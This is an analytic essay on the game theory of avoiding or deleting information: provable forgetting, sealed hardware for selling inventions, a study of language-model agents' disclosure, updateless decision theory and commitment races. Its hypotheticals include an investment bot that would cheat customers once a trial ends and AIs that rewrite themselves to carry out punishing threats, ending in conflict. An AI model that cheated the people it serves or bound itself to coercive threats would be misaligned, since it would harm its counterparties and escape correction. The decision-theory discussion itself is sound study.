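Suppose the players guess whether the trillionth digit of pi is odd or even, instead of guessing the card. Player 1 calculates the digit, then deletes the result while Player 2 watches. If he has time to repeat the calculation before he guesses, she should assume he will, just as she would assume he had looked at the card if looking were free and secret. She then copies his guess, and he gets 2.

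To restore his payoff of 3, he must also show that he can't recover the digit in time. He might manage this if the calculation takes a week and the game starts in an hour. An agent that simulates its rival would have to delete its model of the rival, or lose the ability to run it. In the game where a human asks for 9 of the 10 dollars, the artificial agent could delete its forecast, but it would get the same forecast the next time it ran the model.

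A deleted fact can also leave traces. Suppose a buyer learns that a seller will go no lower than $1.80, sets aside exactly $1.80, and deletes the seller's limit from her records. The budget still reveals it. She would have to undo every belief and plan the number had influenced, including some she no longer connects with it. A program could instead restore a complete backup from before it learned the number, but it would lose everything else it had learned since.

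Someone else may still remember the answer after Player 1 forgets it. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven", an outsider who has information relevant to a game and can influence its outcome by choosing what to tell the players. If a maven could give Player 1 the answer again, Player 2 would have to take that into account.

### Using a fact and then deleting it

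An agent that never learns a fact avoids all this trouble, but sometimes it needs the fact for another purpose. Suppose a private quiz pays Player 1 an extra 2 points for naming the card's colour before he plays the guessing game. Player 2 knows whether he has looked and whether he has forgotten, but doesn't learn his answer. His expected payoffs are:

| Player 1's plan | Quiz | Guessing game | Total |
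|---|---|---|---|
| Never look | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Look and remember | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Look, answer the quiz, then provably forget | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The third plan works because he knows in advance what he needs the colour for, and can delete it before it affects anything else. Most facts are harder to confine to a single use. An agent that deletes a fact after one foreseen use also loses the uses it didn't foresee, and it may not know in which later games it would do better without the fact.

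Schlegel and Sun describe a more general tool, an imaginary pill called X. Other players see the agent take it, and the agent remembers taking it. The agent can choose beforehand what X will make it forget, including things it hasn't yet observed, and it can't remember them later. These assumptions mean the agent can't forget in secret or recalculate what it forgot, but if it took X only after bad news, taking it would still reveal that the news was bad.

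In one example, credited to Wei Dai, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two consecutive days. The customer wants one item each day and values it the same both times. The pharmacist knows only that this value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

If the seller remembers the first day, she starts with a price of 0.3. A customer who buys at that price reveals that he values the item highly, so she charges him 0.6 the next day. He can foresee this, so he buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him. If he doesn't buy, she keeps the price at 0.3. With probability 0.4 she earns 0.9 over the two days, and with probability 0.3 she earns 0.3, so her average is 0.45.

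If the customer knows that she will forget him overnight, he has no reason to hold back from buying on the first day. She charges 0.5 on both days, and half of all customers buy twice. She earns an average of 0.5 per customer over the two days, which is 0.05 more than she earns when she remembers him.

The seller would earn even more if she only pretended to forget. She could cut the price to 0.25 on the second day for customers who had refused to pay 0.5 on the first, and half of them would buy. This would raise her average earnings to about 0.56, so a sensible customer would want proof that she had really forgotten.

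Sometimes one agent's forgetting achieves nothing, even when everyone can see it. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills any owner who offers too little. The killings pay because later owners hear of them and offer more. If a single owner forgets the earlier killings, the gang will still kill him for a low offer, to frighten the others. If all the owners take X together while the gang watches, they can no longer respond to its record, so killing gains it nothing and it accepts low offers. (They still risk facing a gang that kills over low offers for its own sake.)

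### Inspecting a secret in sealed hardware

People can't take X, but software can do something similar. A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what happens inside. It can also issue an *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of which program it is running. Someone who checks the program can see in advance that it will delete what it learns.

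*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the sale of inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea he hasn't seen, but once he has seen it, he can use it without paying. The inventor foresees this, so she shows him nothing and develops the invention alone. If it would be worth 100 with his backing and 40 without it, she gets 40 and he gets nothing.

In their scheme, each side sends an AI agent into the sealed environment. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the agents bargain over a price. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either withdraws, the hardware deletes the session. The agents split the gain from cooperating equally, so the investor pays 70 and keeps 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the hardware is secure and the agents faithfully serve their owners, full disclosure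 is the only equilibrium outcome. The investor gains because he has given up the ability to remember the idea without paying for it.

The scheme sets the rule for deletion before anyone learns the secret, so the investor can't change his mind once he has seen it. He still learns whether the agents reached a deal, and outside this simple model, he might infer something about the invention from a failed negotiation.

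The hardware can protect only secrets below a certain value, because the companies that supply it might steal a sufficiently valuable one. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret among several suppliers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each supplier's breach, and *C* the penalty each pays if anyone detects the theft. Stealing a secret worth *ω* doesn't pay as long as

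*ω* ≤ *kC* [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a supplier has a one-half chance of being detected and faces a $1 million penalty, it can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 million. If three suppliers would have to collude, and their chances of detection are independent, the limit rises to $21 million. An inventor with a more valuable idea can reveal only part of it.

Mistakes by the AI agents needn't ruin the scheme. A spending cap limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low. The hardware is a more serious worry. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by timing memory operations, for example, and anyone who can do that can keep a copy of what the program was supposed to delete.

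Even perfect deletion helps only if the other side trusts it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, had ten language models play an inventor's agent answering an investor's agent. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Over 2,000 runs, the averages were:

| What the inventor's agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
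|---|---|
| A message said they were not secure | 0.30 |
| A message said they were secure | 0.45 |
| A message said they were secure, and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| A message said they were secure, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check than they did with the message alone. A successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, but GPT-4o's fell by 0.53, and two other models also revealed less. On average, the agents revealed barely more with the proof than with an unsupported claim of security, and they still held back about half of what they could have revealed.

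None of the models ran in a real sealed environment, and the checks were simulated. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of trust, since a model may guard an invention out of habit. But an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, which Bottazzi and Park also describe, had a similar result. Language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under a guarantee of deletion than when they negotiated normally.

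### What a memory is worth

Erasing a memory also deprives the agent of useful information. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures this loss with the *value of recall*, which is a player's payoff with perfect memory divided by the payoff without it. For a lone player who plays as well as possible, this ratio is never below 1.

They show that a lone player can lose from forgetting for only two reasons. One is *absentmindedness*, which means she can't tell whether she has already faced the same decision. Suppose Lenny must choose left twice and then right twice to win a prize of 1, but his memory resets after every choice. Since each choice looks the same to him, he can do no better than toss a coin each time, which wins one time in sixteen. Perfect memory would guarantee the prize, so the value of recall is 16. With *n* choices, half left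 and half right, it is 2^*n*.

For games without chance events, Berker and colleagues use the forgetful player's chance of reaching the best outcome to derive an upper bound on how much memory can multiply his payoff. If Lenny had to go left three times and then right once to win, he should choose left three quarters of the time. He would then win with probability (3/4)³ × 1/4, or about 0.105, so memory could multiply his payoff by at most about 9.5.

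A player can also lose by forgetting the result of a chance event. Suppose Dory sees which of *n* equally likely options chance has picked, and must name it twice to win. If she forgets it after the first time, she wins with probability 1/*n*, so remembering it multiplies her chance of winning by *n*. In a game with a single chance event and no absentmindedness, memory can multiply the payoff by at most the number of possible results. If a game has both problems, the two bounds multiply, so a bound of 16 from absentmindedness and a bound of 6 from chance give a combined bound of 96.

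Computing the exact value of recall is NP-hard, even for a single player. Choosing which memories to restore when the player can have only a limited number is also NP-hard. No known method solves either problem quickly in every case, so an agent deciding what to delete may have to rely on rough estimates of what each memory is worth.

With a second player, the value of recall can fall all the way to zero. In Berker and colleagues' example, a customer can walk away from an investment bot or let it manage her money after a free trial. If she walks away, she keeps 0.1 and the bot gets nothing. Otherwise, the payoffs are:

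| What the bot does | Bot's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats during the trial | 0 | 0.2 |
| Behaves during the trial, then cheats | 3 | 0 |
| Behaves throughout | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the bot can't remember whether the trial is over. If it cheats with probability *c* whenever it has to choose, its expected payoff is 2 − *c* − *c*², which is highest when it never cheats. The customer knows this and trusts the bot, so the bot gets 2 and she gets 1. With perfect memory, the bot would cheat only after the trial. The customer would foresee this and walk away, so the bot would get 0 and she would get 0.1.

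Forgetting works here because it is built into the bot from the start, the customer knows about it, and it doesn't depend on anything the bot learns. The bot's maker could instead give it a perfect memory and promise that it will act as if it had none. But once the bot has the customer's money and knows the trial is over, it earns 3 by breaking that promise and only 2 by keeping it.

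## Why can the agent not simply ignore what it knows?

Alice could see Bob's steering wheel in the road and still drive as if she had never looked. If Bob had expected that, he would have kept the wheel. But once he has thrown it away, she has no reason to ignore what she saw, and Bob knows this. The follower in the duopoly faces the same problem.

Threats can fail for the same reason. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, Alice tells Bob that if he steals from her, she will hunt him down and beat him up. Suppose she loses 10 if he steals and a further 30 if she takes revenge. Once he has stolen, revenge would only raise her loss from 10 to 40, so she doesn't take it. Bob can foresee this, so he steals. If she were certain to take revenge, he would steal only with some small probability *q*, and her expected loss would be 40*q*. This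 is less than 10 if *q* is below 1/4, so in that case she does better with a policy of taking revenge.

Game theorists agree that it is an equilibrium for Alice to plan revenge and Bob not to steal, because neither could gain by changing plans alone. But they usually rule it out by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means a plan must be a best response at every point the game could reach, including points the plan prevents the players from reaching. Revenge and driving straight at a car that can't turn both fail this test. An updateless agent drops the requirement and judges each plan as a whole before play begins, then carries out whichever part applies.

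### Fixing the policy in advance

The idea comes from Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a later version, which works like this:

1. Before receiving any input, list every policy, meaning every way of assigning an action to each input the agent might receive.
2. For each policy *f*, calculate its expected payoff, EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*). Here *E* runs over the ways events might unfold, M(*f*, *E*) is the prior probability of *E* if the agent follows *f*, and U(*E*) is the payoff.
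3. Keep the policy with the highest expected payoff, *f*\*.
4. On receiving an input *X*, take the action *f*\*(*X*).

The agent uses the input only in the last step, to look up its action. As long as it remembers *f*\*, it never has to calculate an expected payoff again. But finding *f*\* can take an enormous amount of work. Even with only two actions and twenty possible inputs, there are more than a million policies, so a real agent would have to take shortcuts.

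An updateless agent can still act on what it sees. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes an AI that draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red and five white. Before each draw, the AI states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Judged by its prior before the first draw, the best policy is to base each answer on the balls that are left. The AI therefore answers 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, exactly as an updateful agent would.

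Dai's first version chose an action separately for each input, which could lead to a poor choice. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers only its action after heads may take $10 because it expects that it would have taken $10 after tails. Comparing whole policies avoids this, since taking $20 whichever way the coin lands is the best of the four possible policies.

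### Normal drivers and crazy ones

*Open-minded updatelessness* applies this method to Chicken with two types of opponent. A "normal" Bob is the perfect predictor described earlier, while a "crazy" Bob dares whatever Alice's policy is. She can't tell which one she is facing, and her prior gives probability *p* to the crazy one. With the payoffs used so far, her four policies compare as follows:

| Alice's policy | Against normal Bob | Against crazy Bob | Expected payoff |
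|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve whatever he does | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Swerve if he dares, dare if he swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Copy him | −0.5 | −10 | −0.5 − 9.5*p* |
| Dare whatever he does | 0 | −10 | −10*p* |

Copying him is always worse than always daring, so the earlier threshold still holds, and she gains by ignoring a dare only if *p* is below 1/10. If she puts *p* at 5 percent, always daring is worth −0.5, half a point more than yielding.

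Her own policy determines what she can infer from seeing Bob dare. If she would yield, a normal Bob and a crazy Bob would both dare, so she can't tell which one he is. If she would never yield, only a crazy Bob dares, so when he does, she knows her policy could not have deterred him. She still can't make an exception and yield to him, because a normal Bob would foresee the exception and dare too.

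The threshold is stricter if a normal Bob sometimes misjudges her. Let *a* be the probability that he correctly predicts whether she would yield. Even if she is sure he isn't crazy, always daring is better only if *a* is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If *a* is 95 percent, *p* must be below 1/21.

On the other hand, she may not need to ignore every dare. Suppose she dares whenever Bob swerves, and when he dares, she randomly dares back one time in five and otherwise yields. A normal Bob then expects −2 from daring and −1 from swerving, so he swerves and she gets 0. Against a crazy Bob she now loses 2.8 on average instead of 10. This policy is worth −2.8*p*, which is better than always yielding if *p* is below about 36 percent. It works only if Bob can foresee the odds but not the random draw. If he could also foresee the draw, he would dare whenever she was going to yield, and the threshold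 would go back to 10 percent.

### When an agent can start

Once Alice has seen the dare, following the updateless policy looks like a mistake by her current estimates. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, examines what could motivate an agent to follow such a policy if nobody built it to do so.

An updateful agent that expects to meet predictors can gain by resolving now to act, from now on, as it would have wanted to commit itself to act. But this resolution gives it no reason to ignore anything it already knew. If Alice becomes updateless when the wheel is already on the road, the prior she uses assigns probability 1 to Bob going straight, and the best policy by that prior is to swerve. Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, likewise recommends in *In defense of anthropically updating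 EDT* that an agent become updateless with respect to the prior it has when it makes the change.

The timing of the forecast can matter too. If Bob made his forecast last week and Alice makes her resolution today, a causal decision theorist would point out that her resolution can't have affected his forecast, so it gives her no reason to ignore his dare. An evidential agent might still count its resolution as evidence of what Bob predicted.

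*Disentangling four motivations* also considers reasons that would apply to facts the agent has always known. The agent might care about what happens in possibilities that didn't occur, such as the predictor's coin landing tails. It would then have a reason to pay the predictor $100 even if it had always known the result. This reason doesn't apply well to the digits of pi, since there is no possible world in which an even digit is odd.

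The agent might also suspect that it is part of the predictor's simulation. If Alice sees Bob dare, she may exist only in his forecast, where her refusal to swerve would make the real Bob swerve. But a rough simulation might not act as the real Alice would. Bob could also simulate someone who reasons like Alice but has different goals, and who would therefore gain nothing by helping her. Neither this reason nor the previous one seems strong enough for Alice to risk a crash.

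*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* recommends that AI systems keep updating at least until they know as much as their designers. Some people argue for making a system updateless from the outset, because an updateful system would choose to become updateless as soon as it could. The essay objects that the designers already know things the system's prior leaves out. If they know that the predictor's coin has landed heads, a system with a fifty-fifty prior will still hand over $100 of their money for the sake of a prize they know it can't win.

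This is a good objection to starting from a very ignorant prior. The policy of paying is worth $450 only to an agent that doesn't yet know how the coin landed. If the agent waits, opponents can exploit whatever it learns in the meantime.

### Does an updateless agent ever need to avoid information?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a decision theory closely related to updateless decision theory, thinks an updateless agent has no reason to stay ignorant. On his view, such an agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. It may then have to pass up the action that would be best in the situation it turns out to be in, but it never accepted choosing that action as the standard of rationality. Yudkowsky allows an exception for cases where a "perverse" agent punishes others just for having learned something, and he expects the perverse agent to lose by doing so.

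A version of Good's proof that uses policies instead of actions supports him. Because ignoring a signal is one of the available policies, receiving it can't make the best policy worse by the agent's prior. The proof holds only if other agents respond to the agent's policy and not to whether the agent has looked. If Bob knows that Alice always dares, she can watch him without giving him a reason to dare.

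Martín Soto, who has worked with Abram Demski on a formal theory of updatelessness, accepts that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. He admits that he was partly caricaturing such agents when he described them as scared of information. He is concerned with how the agent decides which facts its actions should depend on. Even if it learns everything first and then chooses which facts to use, it needs a procedure for choosing.

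Alice's procedure for deciding whether to use what she knows may take all the facts into account. She then sees the wheel, asks herself whether to use what she has seen, and does so because it saves her nine points. Bob can foresee this as easily as he could foresee her swerving without the extra step. Alternatively, her prior may fix the choice in advance, which makes her updateless. She then keeps her advantage, but she can't use a fact that she is committed to disregarding, even if it turns out to be important. For example, she may have settled on daring because she thought that 5 percent of drivers were crazy. If she then discovers that the true figure is 30 percent, daring is worth −3 and yielding is worth −1, but she will still dare unless her policy allows for such discoveries.

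A better policy would make some allowance for crazy drivers. Suppose that before the race Alice can read a report on what percentage of drivers are crazy, and that her prior is split equally between 2 percent and 14 percent.

| Alice's policy | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Disregard the report and always dare | −0.8 |
| Always dare if it says 2 percent, yield to a dare if it says 14 percent | −0.6 |
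| The same, but Bob can make it say 14 percent every time | −1 |

The agent gains by using the report if it is honest, even though Bob knows that she will use it, but she would do better to disregard it if he can forge it. She therefore has to judge whether he could have tampered with the report before she reads it, and she may judge wrongly.

Soto doesn't object to such policies. An updateless agent can even choose to be updateful about nearly everything, if that looks best from its prior. But he denies that any rule for separating safe facts from dangerous ones works for every set of beliefs an agent might have. He also thinks that most deliberation is probably safe, and that the problem may be solvable for the priors that agents actually have. He agrees with Yudkowsky that an agent that only wants to maximize its expected payoff according to its prior should be updateless.

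Yudkowsky and Soto therefore disagree less than it first appears. Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, and he accepts that it will sometimes knowingly choose an action that is worse in its actual situation. But Good's proof guarantees only that the agent does well as judged by its own prior. Soto is right that this gives the agent little protection if the prior is badly mistaken or leaves out something that turns out to matter. He also doubts that two updateless agents with different priors would choose compatible policies.

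### Updating on computations but not on observations

Another participant in the same debate proposed a simple rule, under which the agent would revise its beliefs on anything it works out for itself but stay updateless about anything it observes. The agent would then never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would still pay the predictor who tosses a coin, but it would refuse if he instead used a digit of pi that the agent had calculated. The proposer thinks such games are rare and is willing to lose them.

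The proposal would protect Alice from the steering wheel, because she learns about it by seeing it and so would go on acting as her prior recommends. But it wouldn't protect her if she could work out by reasoning that Bob was going to dare. The artificial agent that shared $10 with a human learned of his demand for $9 by simulating him, so under this rule it would still update on the simulation and ask for $1. An opponent could therefore get around the rule by being easy to predict.

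Soto objects that the line between computations and observations isn't sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that we can't cleanly separate truths of logic and meaning from truths about the world. The proposer saw no difficulty, because an observation is whatever reaches the agent from outside and a computation is whatever it does internally. That works well for a card or a coin, but it is harder to apply if Bob sends Alice a copy of the program that drives his car. If she runs it and finds that it will dare, she has observed the program and computed the result, and the rule doesn't settle which part she should update on. The rule also implies that an agent would ignore the trillionth digit of pi if it read the digit in a book, but not if it calculated the digit itself.

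Soto is willing to assume, despite this objection, that all sufficiently advanced agents would classify facts in the same way. He is more worried that they wouldn't all follow the rule. If every agent updated on its computations, none would have to fear that the others would exploit it for doing so. But if some agents ignore what they could work out about their opponents and commit to aggressive demands, an agent that follows the rule will work out that they have done this and give way. Soto would follow the rule if he were very sure that everyone else did, but he doubts that they would, because agents may start with quite different priors and make some commitments early.

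The proposer replied that this drawback is worth accepting, and that an agent could reduce it by making specific commitments where they matter, for example by building another agent to play for it. Soto answered that the agent would have to choose those commitments before it had thought much about them, so they might be bad ones. His answer shows that the proposal isn't a complete solution, but not that the remaining losses are large. The case for the rule depends mostly on how often an agent would meet opponents who exploit its reasoning, which nobody in the exchange estimated.

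### Following the policy and being believed

DiGiovanni points out that an updateless policy helps an agent in bargaining only if the agent can follow it when the time comes and can convince the other side that it will. He considers both big assumptions.

Following the earlier policy may be hard because updating works well in nearly every other decision. The agent has to resist a strong habit when it has the most to lose by doing so, although DiGiovanni allows that this may be easier for an AI than for a person. The agent may also have to work out afterwards which policy would have looked best beforehand. When Alice sees Bob dare, she has to reconstruct the probability she would have given to his being crazy. An estimate above 1/10 would now excuse her from following the policy, so she has a motive to remember it as higher than it was. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* adds that people can't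 completely lock themselves into a policy and have to allow for being tempted to abandon it later.

Being believed is a separate problem unless Bob is a perfect predictor. Suppose that he has only an opinion about whether Alice would go straight if he dared. Her payoffs, if she dares whenever he swerves, are:

| | Bob believes that she wouldn't yield | Bob believes that she would yield |
|---|---|---|
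| **She really wouldn't yield** | 0 | −10 |
| **She really would yield** | 0 | −1 |

Alice benefits only from Bob's belief that she won't yield, because once his belief is fixed, actually being unwilling to yield never helps her. An agent that would yield therefore has an incentive to pretend that it wouldn't, and since Bob knows this, he has reason to doubt her. DiGiovanni notes that other agents may also doubt that an agent won't yield simply because they normally expect agents to update.

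Bob doesn't have to be certain that Alice would go straight, however. If he thinks the probability is *b*, daring is worth −10*b* to him and swerving is worth −1, so he swerves if *b* is above 1/10. Alice needs only a little credibility because a crash would be ten times as bad for Bob as giving way. If it were only twice as bad, *b* would have to be above 1/2.

The card game shows how doubt can hurt an agent even when nobody means to punish it for learning. If Player 1 looks at the card openly and promises to ignore it, Player 2 has no more reason to believe him than if he claimed to have forgotten the card, so she still copies his guess. She can see that he has looked but can't see his policy, so the condition that Good's proof needs doesn't hold, even though she isn't being perverse in Yudkowsky's sense.

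A human player who has looked at the card can do little more than promise to ignore it. A program could offer more evidence by letting its opponent read its code, or by using the kind of attestation described earlier to prove which code it is running. The opponent would still have to work out what the program would do in the situation that matters, and be sure that nobody could change the code before then.

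## What happens when both sides avoid learning about each other?

If Alice can gain by not letting Bob's choice affect hers, Bob can gain in the same way. Suppose both drivers wear blindfolds and each knows that the other does. As a commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* points out, neither has a reason to throw out their steering wheel, because the other wouldn't see it. But each must still choose whether to dare or swerve, using only a prior about what the other will do.

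Daring is better for a driver who thinks the other driver is less than 1 in 19 likely to dare. Suppose Alice and Bob each put that chance at 3 percent. Daring then has an expected payoff of −0.3 and swerving about −0.52, so they both dare and both get −10. If both had swerved, each would have got −0.5.

Each driver chose correctly given their prior, but both priors were badly wrong. Alice could have caught her mistake by asking what a driver like her would do in Bob's position. Her estimate would then have risen well above 1 in 19, and she would have swerved. But she is trying to avoid that kind of reasoning, because if Bob could foresee it, he would dare. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about updateless agents. When two of them refuse to let their demands depend on each other's, they are again playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves, and nothing guarantees that their priors match.

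### The race to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo described the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). It arises among agents that judge their options only by expected consequences, even if somebody rigged those options to exploit them. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and gives in when a threat against it is credible enough. When two of these agents meet, they can end up in a *commitment race*, in which each gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

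Suppose each driver can either commit to daring right away or wait to see what the other has done. If both wait, they play ordinary Chicken, and we can assume they leave it to chance and each expects a payoff of −0.53.

| | Bob waits | Bob commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice waits** | Alice −0.53, Bob −0.53 | Alice −1, Bob 0 |
| **Alice commits** | Alice 0, Bob −1 | Alice −10, Bob −10 |

This is another game of Chicken, with committing in place of daring. Alice does better by committing if she thinks the chance that Bob will commit is below 10/181, or about 5.5 percent.

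Kokotajlo stresses that which agent commits "first" depends on what each knew about the other when it chose, not on clock time. An agent gives way to the commitments it already knew about. In the game where a human and an artificial agent divide $10, the agent could write down its request an hour before the human and still come second, because it had already worked out that he would ask for $9. Two agents can also both come first, if each commits before thinking about the other.

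The race pushes agents to commit while they know very little. Kokotajlo compares it to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either grabbing most of a pot of money or letting it grow. Both gain if they leave it alone for a while, but each wants to grab it just before the other does. A commenter objected that an agent able to bind itself permanently would be very reluctant to do so. Kokotajlo agrees that such an agent has reason to hesitate, but thinks the race will make it hesitate less than would be best for everyone.

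Soto describes the same pressure in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). An agent that notices the danger of thinking about its rival may commit after three seconds of thought, with little idea of what it has failed to consider. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he could not make the resolution binding.

### Clashing standards of fairness

Agents can get into the same trouble without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory, then modify themselves to punish heavily anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

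The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 hours of computer time to divide, and get nothing unless they agree. Each gains one point per hour, but Bob has no use for more than 6 hours. The two solutions are:

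| | Alice's hours | Bob's hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash** | 6 | 6 |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 8 | 4 |

The Nash solution splits the time equally because 6 × 6 is the largest product available. Alice could get at most 12 hours and Bob at most 6, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of their maximum.

Both standards are easy to defend. Bob can say that he and Alice get equal use out of every hour in an equal split. Alice can answer that an equal split gives him everything he could want and her only half. If she has vowed to insist on 8 hours and he on 6, their demands add up to 14 when only 12 are available, and each sees the other as a bully. They may have made these vows long before they knew which of them would benefit. If each had adopted the other's standard, they would have asked for only 10 hours in total.

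The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar disaster in 1984, in a passage that a commenter quotes under *The Commitment Races problem*. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, even when doing so harms him, and uses them to enslave the other. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and lets the bomber see the change. But one day the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the slave gives him a coconut. The slave refuses, the bomber carries out his threat, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to change himself but irrational to refuse the coconut.

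### Reputation and repeated play

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare in most people's lives, partly because of reputation. A child who hands over lunch money can expect the bully to come back, so it may be worth refusing today and taking a beating. Kokotajlo accepts this, but doubts that reputation would protect AI systems as well as it protects people. A program can bind itself permanently by changing its own code, which people can't do. It may also be able to make a threat so severe that its target cares more about avoiding it than about looking tough to others. And an AI that gives in may not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit its weakness.

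Playing repeatedly doesn't settle who gives way, either. By the folk theorem, a repeated game has equilibria with almost any division that gives each player more than they could secure alone, provided the players care enough about the future. Suppose Alice and Bob divide $10 every day. If he convinces her that he will reject every split forever unless he gets $9, she does best to take $1 a day. If she convinces him first, she gets the $9. The theorem leaves many outcomes possible, and an early commitment is one way to select among them. Kokotajlo says he didn't mean the theorem as a proof that the first to commit wins.

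### Rejecting unfair demands in proportion

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. He illustrates this with the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair. If the proposer demands $6, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that he expects slightly less than $5. If he demands $9, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9. He can't gain by demanding more than half, so he has no reason to rush to commit to such a demand. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* concludes from this strategy that smart agents probably won't threaten one another or take part in commitment races.

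The responder risks fairly little by following the rule. If a proposer will demand $9 no matter what, she averages about 56 cents by following it and would get $1 by always accepting. If he adapts to her policy, she gets $5 by following it and would get only $1 by always accepting. The rule is therefore better for her unless more than 90 percent of proposers will demand $9 no matter what. When Alice used a similar randomised policy in Chicken, the corresponding limit was about 36 percent, because a crash is so much worse than giving way.

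It also limits the damage when standards of fairness differ. If Alice proposes to take 8 hours of computer time and Bob thinks 6 would be fair, he accepts with a probability slightly below three quarters. On average, she gets about 6 hours and he gets about 3. They waste about a quarter of the computer time but avoid open conflict.

DiGiovanni replies that the rule fully solves the problem only if practically everyone follows it or if proposers adapt to it, and he doubts both assumptions. The responder doesn't adapt her policy to the proposer's, because she doesn't want him to exploit her. The proposer can reason the same way. He might fix his demand at $9 without considering her policy, expecting most responders to give in.

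Even a few pushovers, who accept any offer, could make this worthwhile. If one responder in ten is a pushover and the rest follow the rule, a demand of $9 earns the proposer about $5.40 on average. The other responders can remove the temptation by accepting $1 only half the time. But if more than five responders in nine are pushovers, the proposer gains by demanding $9 even if everyone else always refuses.

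Soto also objects that an opponent can punish standards of fairness as well as offers. Suppose Bob thinks he deserves $7, and he refuses deals more often the further a responder's standard is from his own. Alice's rule gives Bob a reason to make offers that are fair by her standard, but his rule gives her a reason to adopt his standard. Yudkowsky answers that sufficiently smart agents won't reward an opponent for trying to be one step cleverer, and will just refuse its demands. Soto points out that whoever refuses loses money too.

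### Is there really a hurry?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the time pressure. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) An agent weakens its position only when it looks at its rival's commitment, and the post argues that the agent can choose when to look. Until then, it can think about its own demand for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't imagine the rival too accurately.

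The post also argues that demands needn't be all or nothing. Suppose each side claims a share of a pie without seeing the other's claim. If the claims overlap, each side destroys whatever the other holds beyond the share it had left for them. It then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which it falls short of its own claim. If both claim 51 percent, each leaves 49 for the other, and the destruction stops when each holds *x* percent, where

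*x* = 49 − ½(51 − *x*).

This gives *x* = 47, so each side gets only 3 points less than in an equal split. The extra penalty makes greedy claims risky. Without it, a side that claimed 70 percent would still keep 49 if its rival had claimed 51, and would keep all 70 if its rival had claimed only 30.

An agent can't always avoid a clash just by looking before it commits. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. They could make their demands conditional and back down if the two were incompatible. But each may fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more, and so stick to an unconditional demand. If both had adopted the pie rule, each would lose three points for every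 point that both claim above 50. They would each end up with 20 percent, which is a heavy loss but better than losing everything.

Four days after publication, an update to the 2025 post reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might give way to any rival that locked in its demand before considering how the agent would respond, since this seems to avoid pointless fights without having encouraged rivals who never thought about it. But if agents make such exceptions, a rival does best to lock in a large demand without thinking, so rivals again have a reason to hurry. The post now claims only that a small overlap needn't escalate into a disaster.

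Before that update, a commenter had argued that an agent should refuse a rival's unfair demand even if the rival can no longer change it, because refusing punishes the earlier decision to make it. There is a similar exchange under *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. A driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder, since her willingness to swerve isn't why it is rolling towards her. If she also swerves for agents that have made themselves as unresponsive as boulders, she gives others a reason to do the same. She would like to swerve only for real boulders, but agents that want her to swerve will try to look like boulders.

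### Will capable agents agree on a method?

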